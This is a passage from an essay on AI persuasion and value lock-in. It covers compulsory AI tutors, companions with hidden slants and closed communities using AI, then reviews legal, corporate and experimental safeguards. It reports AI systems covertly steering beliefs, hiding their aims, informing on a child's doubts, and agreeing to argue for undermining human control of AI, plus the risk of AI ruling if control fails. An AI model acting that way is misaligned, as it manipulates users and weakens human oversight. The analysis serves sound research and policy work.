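Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are least sure that anyone could make AI systems reliably loyal and keep them that way, and current methods for controlling AI are far from good enough to do this. They think that if these methods remain inadequate while AI grows much more powerful, AI systems might end up ruling with values nobody chose.

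MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have such effects. He points out that a government could start with imperfect control. It might first make itself safe for 10 years, use those years to become safe for 20 more, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also thinks a future dictator might not need to repress anyone, because most citizens could be digital beings designed to approve of the regime.

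The usual objection is that no social order has ever escaped change. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee change in the future, but it isn't evidence that a social order can become permanent. That depends on whether anyone can build the loyal AI systems the argument requires.

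In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist objects more specifically that rulers and subjects both keep evolving, and that the subjects who find ways around the system do best. An AI with fixed values would eventually lose to opponents who adapt. An AI that also adapted might stay in power, but its own values could then change, so the order wouldn't be permanent.

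This objection confuses learning new methods with changing aims. Finnveden and colleagues try to distinguish the two, since an AI could in principle learn new methods while keeping the same aims, though they admit that they can't rule out drift. The process the objection describes is also very slow. Another contributor to the discussion notes that AI could change much faster than people evolve, and a government might alter human biology itself. The psychologist's comparison with modern China is more useful. The Communist Party has held power for decades while its policies changed a great deal, so keeping a regime in power is easier than keeping its values fixed.

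"Permanent" is also a stricter test than necessary. Japan's ban on Christianity lasted more than 250 years, which is short on an evolutionary timescale but spanned ten generations.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics would want such an order, because they are certain they're right and see no reason to let later generations reconsider. An AI that faithfully carried out a fanatical owner's wishes would make matters worse. The essay also notes that fanatics now control only a small fraction of the world economy, so they start from a weak position.

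An order that AI systems enforced every day would be a maintained change. Studies of Russia and East Germany measure what remained after the pressure stopped, so they don't show how long such an order would hold. Its subjects might be ready to return to their old religion within a week of being freed, but the evidence on rebound would matter only if the order fell. Even then, evidence from Japan suggests that after a long enough ban most people would have nothing to return to. MacAskill's designed citizens differ because they would hold the official values sincerely, and if they designed their successors in the same way, the change would sustain itself.

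### A compulsory school tutor

The same questions are useful for any nearer-term use of AI: do people have other beliefs to compare with what they hear, does the influence ever stop, and if it did, who would pass on the new belief?

A government could require every pupil to use the same AI tutor, and several governments already try to shape what models say. China's 2023 rules make providers restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Newer rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that neither companions' output nor their training data may violate "socialist core values". The newer rules also ban emotional manipulation and limit children's use of companions, but they exclude education services, which remain under the 2023 rules.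 An AI tutor in China would therefore have to follow the political limits, but the new protections against emotional dependence would not apply to it.

The United States has used its buying power instead. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns these requirements into a contract clause and warns that breaking it may end the contract. The Pentagon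 issued its own templates on 20 October 2026.

The American order covers what federal agencies buy, not what the public may use, so it is much narrower than China's rules. As written, it also requires neutrality rather than loyalty. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and the clause gives only one example of a dogma. Companies that don't want to maintain two versions of a model might also give the public the version they sell to the government.

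States also influence models without giving orders. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million such documents, 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

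Waight and colleagues tested whether training on state-scripted news changes a model's answers by giving a small open model extra training on it. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. They also report on their companion site that human judges who didn't know the study's purpose rated a commercial model's Chinese answers about China as more favourable than its English ones in 75 percent of comparisons.

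The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries might write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional. When Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models, the correlation with press freedom was −0.89, and these models had memorised more state media than the older ones.

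AI models may be most exposed to state media in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. An AI tutor trained on this data could repeat the government's views to Uyghur children in their own language, even if nobody had told it to.

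A compulsory AI tutor is close to the coerced changes of the past, so the second premise of the reassuring argument is roughly true here. The first premise is the problem, because the tutor most resembles the campaigns that lasted. Young pupils have few earlier beliefs to return to. After they leave school, newspapers and officials will continue to promote the same beliefs, and in thirty years pupils' parents will have had the same tutor.

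China's new textbooks changed pupils' views only slightly, and an AI tutor might have just as small an effect. A tutor can answer questions that a textbook can't, but a clever pupil can also ask it awkward ones. A tutor that openly attacked a minority's religion or language could provoke the kind of backlash that America's ban on German did. Parents would have less to object to if the tutor never mentioned the minority's history.

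### A companion with a hidden slant

Suppose a company quietly gives a popular companion chatbot a political or moral slant. This is not much like coercion, because nobody has to use the chatbot and it threatens nobody. Most adult users already have opinions and hear other views every day. The stealth experiment is the closest test so far, since its participants had four weeks to get used to a chatbot, and the effect was tiny.

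The result might not apply to values. Few people talk to a chatbot about universal basic income, but users of AI companions often talk about their partners, parents and jobs. For example, a slant towards ambition over loyalty could affect the companion's advice in almost every conversation, without any single piece of advice looking political. Users may also be fond of a companion, which is how Kelman's identification begins.

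If so, Kelman's theory predicts that most of the effect would fade once someone stopped using the companion and no longer cared about it. The reassuring conclusion may well be true here, even though the comparison with coercion doesn't support it.

A change of belief that would otherwise fade within months could last for decades if the person keeps using the AI that caused it. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, an AI only has to persuade people to trust it and come back before the effect wears off, not convince them permanently. Users might also make lasting decisions during that time, such as whether to have children, and raise any children with the values they held then.

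### A closed community

In the third case, a religious or political community uses AI to make sure its children believe what their parents believe, rather than to change anyone's beliefs. Communities have always tried to pass on their beliefs, but it takes a lot of work. They need their own teachers, books and films, and someone has to check what the children read. Their young people also often give up good jobs by staying apart.

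AI could do most of this work cheaply. It could write endless exciting stories in which nobody doubts the faith, teach physics well while leaving out the age of the universe, and tell parents when a child's messages show signs of doubt. If AI also made everyone rich enough not to need a career, people would give up much less by staying apart. The outside world might also look more dangerous. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that people will restrict what their children see for fear that somebody else's AI will manipulate the children, and that fear could be reasonable.

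Small changes in the share of children who stay in a community would have a large effect over several generations. Suppose that 70 percent of each generation's children stay, nobody who leaves comes back, and everyone has the same number of children. After four generations, or roughly a century, 24 percent of the founders' descendants would still belong. If AI raised the retention rate to 95 percent, 81 percent would still belong. After ten generations, 3 percent would still belong at the lower rate and 60 percent at the higher one. Both rates are invented, and real communities can make up for losses by having larger families.

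Evidence about rebound is of little use here, because the children have no suppressed belief to return to. Japan's hidden Christians are a more relevant case. Whole villages kept their religion going together, but its content drifted, and an AI with the original texts could prevent much of that drift. The children would also learn the same beliefs from parents, school and entertainment, and taught beliefs have lasted best under those conditions.

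The arrangement is weakest when a teenager learns that her AI tutor has been reporting her doubts to her parents. She then has a clear threat to resent, and may want to leave more than she would have otherwise. To leave, she would need somewhere to go and some idea of life outside, and a careful community could keep both from her. But few communities could build their own AI, and if they relied on a company's model, an update they hadn't asked for could change what their children learned.

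## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Parents, novelists and friends with good arguments also change people's values, sometimes for life, so a rule against every lasting influence would forbid most of education. Even a narrower rule against AI persuasion would have drawbacks. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that rewarding a model for leaving users' views alone might lead it to stop people from changing their minds when they want to. Before choosing safeguards, we need a way to tell which kinds of influence to restrict.

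### Three tests of acceptable influence

One test is whether the person could notice the influence and refuse it. An AI companion with a hidden slant fails because users can't notice the slant. A compulsory AI tutor fails even if its slant is obvious, because pupils can't refuse to use it. East German families knew what the Jugendweihe was for, but knowing didn't help much when a child who refused could lose a university place.

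Outside observers can't easily tell which influences are worrying. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or well-meant. The researchers tested four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. The results didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved, so searching transcripts for manipulative tactics could miss the conversations that changed beliefs most.

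Children are also a problem for this test. A four-year-old can't notice or refuse most of what her parents teach her, yet few people would call their teaching manipulation.

Another test is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. Good teaching passes this test, since pupils are usually glad of what they learned. But successful indoctrination can pass too, because it changes the values people reflect with. MacAskill's designed citizens would approve of everything, and an East German who grew up without religion will usually approve of that upbringing.

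Asking people beforehand whether they would talk to a system if they knew its aim avoids part of the problem, because they can answer with the values they have before talking to it. Adults can answer that question, but small children can't, so the test works least well for them, even though influence is likely to last longest at their age.

The remaining test compares the change in belief with what would have happened if people had been given good information and had discussed the question with others who disagreed. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which opinion is right.

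### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turned this comparison into an experiment. Its standard comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey their opinions again.

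The study used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. It then recruited 4,088 Americans and had three-quarters of them discuss one of these topics with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

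Across proposals, the average change of opinion after talking to an AI was positively associated with the average change in the original poll, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on policy towards chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such association among the people who had talked about travel. Discussing the subject therefore mattered, and on average the models moved people in roughly the same direction as deliberation had.

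Opinions became more alike in the American political polls but spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not with AI. The models may have flattered users where another citizen would have disagreed with them, but the experiment can't confirm this.

A model could also move people in the same direction as a poll by using bad arguments, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge. Or the match may come from a common source, since experts helped prepare the polls' briefing materials and language models learn from much writing by similar experts. If those experts shared a blind spot, the polls and the models would too, and their agreement would still count as a success on the benchmark.

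For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well on it. They see a weak or negative association as a reason to investigate. That use is sensible, but it covers only questions that somebody has recently polled. Nobody has polled people on whether ambition should come before loyalty, for example, though a slanted AI companion might teach a view on it.

For beliefs that could last for generations, it also matters whether people can change their minds again. A person might reach a view through careful thought and then spend the rest of her life with an AI system that lets her hear nothing else. The historical cases suggest protecting what helps people reconsider, such as other schools, other congregations and private conversation, as well as checking how they first acquired the belief.

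### The treaty ban on coercing belief

The most widely accepted legal protection is Article 18(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. It bans coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 1993 that this also protects unbelievers, and that a state may not get around the ban by restricting believers' access to education, medical care or jobs.

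That describes much of what East Germany did to Christians. East Germany and the Soviet Union both ratified the treaty in 1973, but neither let an independent court enforce it. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Article 18(2) would apply to a state that kept pupils out of university for rejecting what an AI tutor taught. It applies much less clearly to a tutor that leaves things out, because there may be no threat. Article 19 adds a right to hold opinions without interference, and a court could read "interference" as including manipulation, but it would have to justify that reading. It would need no such argument to apply Article 18(2) to somebody who lost a job for going to church.

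### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

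*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets the ban broadly in some respects. The ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, even if nobody intended it to. The Commission also notes that under European consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. This matters for a chatbot that steers users by choosing which true things to tell them.

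The harm condition is much narrower. The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A changed opinion about taxes isn't any of these, nor is a child's sincere belief that her government is always right. Wider damage to society, the number of people affected, their age and how long the harm lasts can all add to the seriousness of a case. But a belief can last without doing its holder any harm that a court would recognise. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous in the case of disinformation.

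A ban without the harm condition would prohibit a lot of useful persuasion. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers lawful because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit large. But with the condition, the companion slanted towards ambition would probably be legal too, unless it led users into something like ruin or a breakdown.

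The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026. The additions, which took effect on 2 December, ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). They don't extend the ban on manipulation.

Developers of the most capable models must also address systemic risks, meaning those that could affect society at large. They can meet this duty by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires developers to always assess harmful manipulation, as well as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

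Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office was hiring 38 more people for the work (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Those recruits will have to deal with cyberattacks and deepfakes as well as persuasion.

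### Rules that developers set for themselves

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that commits the company to extra precautions when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The April 2026 revision keeps a section on manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that revision, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

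OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four potentially catastrophic risks, but the company dropped the category in April 2025. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. This is reasonable if the worry is one sudden disaster, since no single conversation is likely to cause one, but it is less reassuring about the risk of a small influence on hundreds of millions of people over many years.

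The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, is organised around five values, including human agency. In the January 2026 version of its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is close to the test of whether a person could notice the influence, except that Anthropic asks Claude to apply it to itself.

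A company's rules for its own models can apply to conversations that no regulator will ever see. But the company can change them whenever it likes, as OpenAI's decision on persuasion shows, and they don't bind a government that trains its own model.

### AI labels and disclosure of purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. This seems to give people almost no protection against persuasion.

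In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. A label told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, while the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted participants' views by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 percent of those who saw one believed it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, notes that the data come from 2024 and that attitudes to AI may have changed since.

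Earlier research looked more favourable to labels. In an experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But how persuasive people judge something to be can differ from its effect on them, as the experiment on feminism showed. Labels can even do harm. In a study reported by The Debrief, disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

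Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation in the week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was doing so, and it behaved the same way for everyone. Only the information on the screen differed:

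| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 pp |
| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 pp |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 pp |

The label failed because at least 98 percent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, already realised they were talking to an AI. Revealing the purpose halved the effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

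This is nearly the test for manipulation that Strudler's definition suggests, in which researchers tell some users about the hidden aim and measure how much of the effect remains. On that reading, about half the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was for. But the disclosure may also have made people discount good arguments because they disliked the campaign. People who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. If a health department used a chatbot to explain vaccines and disclosed its aim, the chatbot would presumably lose influence in a similar way.

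*Just the Facts*, by contrast, found that a warning about persuasion made no detectable difference. The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, which is more alarming than learning that a chatbot will try to persuade. Their experiment tested everything together, so it can't show which part worked.

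Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has the best experimental support of the safeguards considered here. It forbids nothing, so useful persuasion can continue, though with less effect. The EU already has a similar rule for political advertisements, which must name their sponsor. Disclosure depends on the company or government behind the chatbot telling the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. People may also stop reading a notice they see every day, and notices are of little use to young children.

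### Testing whether models agree to persuade

A developer can also train a model to refuse some persuasive tasks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests this by asking models to persuade someone of claims ranging from the superiority of cake over pie to support for terrorism. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted the clearly harmful tasks, though earlier models from the same companies had often done so in tests published in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them, up from 35 percent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

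Low compliance is therefore achievable, but models don't automatically comply less as they advance. Compliance can also depend on how long a model is set to reason. Gemini 3 Pro attempted around 90 percent of the harmful tasks on a brief reasoning setting and around 25 percent on a long one. All these models are now at least a year old, so the figures are better evidence of how much developers differ than of how any current product behaves.

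The test covers only a small part of the problem. Nearly every government and company wants to prevent terrorist recruitment. But a state wants its official history taught, and a model could teach it faithfully while refusing every extreme request. The models were also far more willing to argue for positions on subjects closer to value lock-in. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI only 15 to 20 percent of the time.

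A blanket refusal wouldn't be an improvement, since students and novelists have good reasons to ask for arguments they don't believe. A better rule might depend on who will read the argument and whether they know where it came from, but that information is often unavailable to the model.

### Measuring the effect months later

None of this shows how long an influence lasts, and developers' own evaluations mostly don't either. In the method that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers measure people's attitudes, have them talk to an AI that may be steering them, measure their attitudes and behaviour again, and then debrief them. Debriefing is the decent thing to do, but it would spoil a later follow-up because people would know that someone had tried to steer them.

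Since most of a shift in political opinion disappears within ten months, an immediate measurement overstates the lasting effect. It could also rank models wrongly if some effects fade faster than others. The obvious remedy is to ask again later, but that takes a lot of people. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimate of 1.9 points had a standard error of about 0.74, with 2,782 people in all conditions together. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting shift of 1 point, a study needs a standard error of about 1 ÷ 2.8, or 0.357. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so with the same design this would take

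2,782 × (0.74 ÷ 0.357)² ≈ 12,000 people

who all come back. Detecting half a point would take four times as many. A simpler design with only two groups would need fewer, but the numbers would still be far larger than in most safety tests.

Small samples already make it hard to measure immediate effects. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's tests suggested that Gemini 3 Pro had roughly twice Gemini 2.5's odds of changing people's beliefs, but the results were too imprecise to establish a difference. Google accurately reported that it saw no evidence of greater manipulative effect, but the test doesn't offer much protection because it could miss a doubling of the odds.

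Researchers couldn't ethically give children a slanted AI tutor to see what happens. But if regions introduce the same tutor in different years, researchers can compare pupils as Cantoni and colleagues did with Chinese textbooks, and then question them again at 25 and 35. Governments would have to start recording which version of the tutor each school uses before every school has one.

### Shorter messages and time to think

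Another possible safeguard is to limit how much an AI can say or how fast. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the best-prepared human debaters. But the limits also reduced the number of facts the AI could give. A person asking about her cancer treatment wants those facts, and so does someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory depends on a misunderstanding. An AI that is only as persuasive as a coached debater is still very persuasive, and it can continue without rest.

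A delay before a decision might be more useful. In the experiment on personal dilemmas, the shift in people's values was gone a few minutes later, when they answered the next dilemma alone. An AI companion could suggest that a user wait until the next day to send a resignation letter, or an employer could give employees a day to withdraw one. Nobody seems to have tested whether a pause would undo the effects of AI persuasion on real decisions, and a pause would do little for someone who goes back to the same companion every evening.

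### Rival systems and private conversation

Communities that kept their beliefs under pressure usually had somewhere else to go, such as an Islamic school in Indonesia or a church in Poland. The equivalent for AI is being able to use a different system. Governments could protect this by refusing to sign exclusive contracts for AI tutors in schools, and by requiring companies to let users take their saved history to a competitor, so that people who leave an AI companion don't have to start over.

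The benefit depends on rival systems being different. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable overall difference in how six models, from six companies in two countries, changed people's opinions. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging, since it suggests that no popular model has an unusual slant. It is also a concern for anyone worried about lock-in, because if every system leans the same way, a user who checks one against another will mistake their agreement for confirmation. In that case, human sources that don't rely on AI, such as a teacher, a library or a relative with unusual opinions, matter more.

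People who doubt an official view need somewhere private to say so. Japan's hidden Christians could keep their faith because officials couldn't hear what they said at home. But privacy makes AI systems harder to inspect, because the most direct way to find out whether an AI companion is slanted is to read its conversations. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that providers may monitor for misuse but says this shouldn't become general monitoring of what their customers do.

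Auditors can avoid most of the conflict by posing as users. The researchers who tested whether assistants treat conservatives differently made up their users' politics and read no real person's messages. Invented users can't show how an AI companion behaves after two years with someone who loves it, but volunteers could donate their conversations so that auditors can study this.

### Children and their parents

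Children have the strongest claim to protection, because they have few earlier beliefs to return to. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, and the Commission's examples include a humanlike system that encourages unhealthy emotional attachment in a child. But the ban again requires significant harm, so it would be hard to apply to a friendly tutor that teaches one view of politics and causes no anxiety.

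Families are the other main protection. Article 18(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to respect parents' liberty to have their children educated according to their own convictions. If Soviet parents had had that liberty, atheist schooling would have faced much more competition.

Parents' freedom to teach their children their own beliefs also protects parents who teach hatred. Antisemitism in Germany outlasted the Nazis partly because families passed it on, even though schools and newspapers opposed it. The same freedom would protect a closed community that uses AI to keep its children from ever encountering doubts about its beliefs. A safeguard that only strengthens parents against the state would make this isolation worse.

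The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected in part because the Court had hardly considered what the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the children will be entitled to make once they grow up.

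This suggests a compromise. Parents may teach what they believe, with AI if they like, but a child should also regularly meet adults and children from outside, learn the subjects she would need to earn a living elsewhere, and have someone to talk to who won't report her. Her tutor might alert her parents if she is in danger, but not if she asks whether God exists. This leaves parents plenty of room to pass on bad values, and some will. The alternative is to let officials decide which families may pass on their beliefs, and in most of the cases in this history, officials did the coercing.

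The effect of such a rule also depends on whom it covers. Members of a sect would see a law aimed at their AI much as Lutherans in Ohio saw the ban on German, and the law might bind their children more closely to the group. A requirement that covers every school, religious or not, gives them less of a grievance, though a community that objects to any outside contact will still resent it.

### Limits on governments

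States ran nearly all the campaigns that changed a whole population's beliefs, yet most rules on AI influence target companies. The AI Act also applies to public bodies that use AI, but each member state decides whether and to what extent its own authorities can be fined. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €1.5 million for EU institutions and at least €35 million for companies.

A regulator with power over AI persuasion could also engage in it. If officials may ban a model for harmful manipulation, a later government could call its opponents' arguments manipulative. Locke made a similar point about rulers and the true religion in his replies to Proast. China's rules for chatbots already combine real protections for users with a duty to respect socialist core values.

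Rules about method are harder to abuse than rules about content. A law can require anyone who runs a persuasive chatbot to disclose its purpose without defining which purposes are good, and it can apply to the education ministry as well as to a political party or a soap company. If the ministry ran an AI tutor in schools, it would have to publish the instructions it gave the model and let outsiders test the model. It would also have to leave pupils' conversations with the tutor unread and accept exam answers that disagree with the tutor.

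A determined dictatorship would ignore these limits, as East Germany ignored the treaty it had ratified. They can help most in countries that still have courts and an opposition, and they have to be in place before a government wants to break them. Once only old people remember another view, few voters will be left to ask for the limits to be restored.
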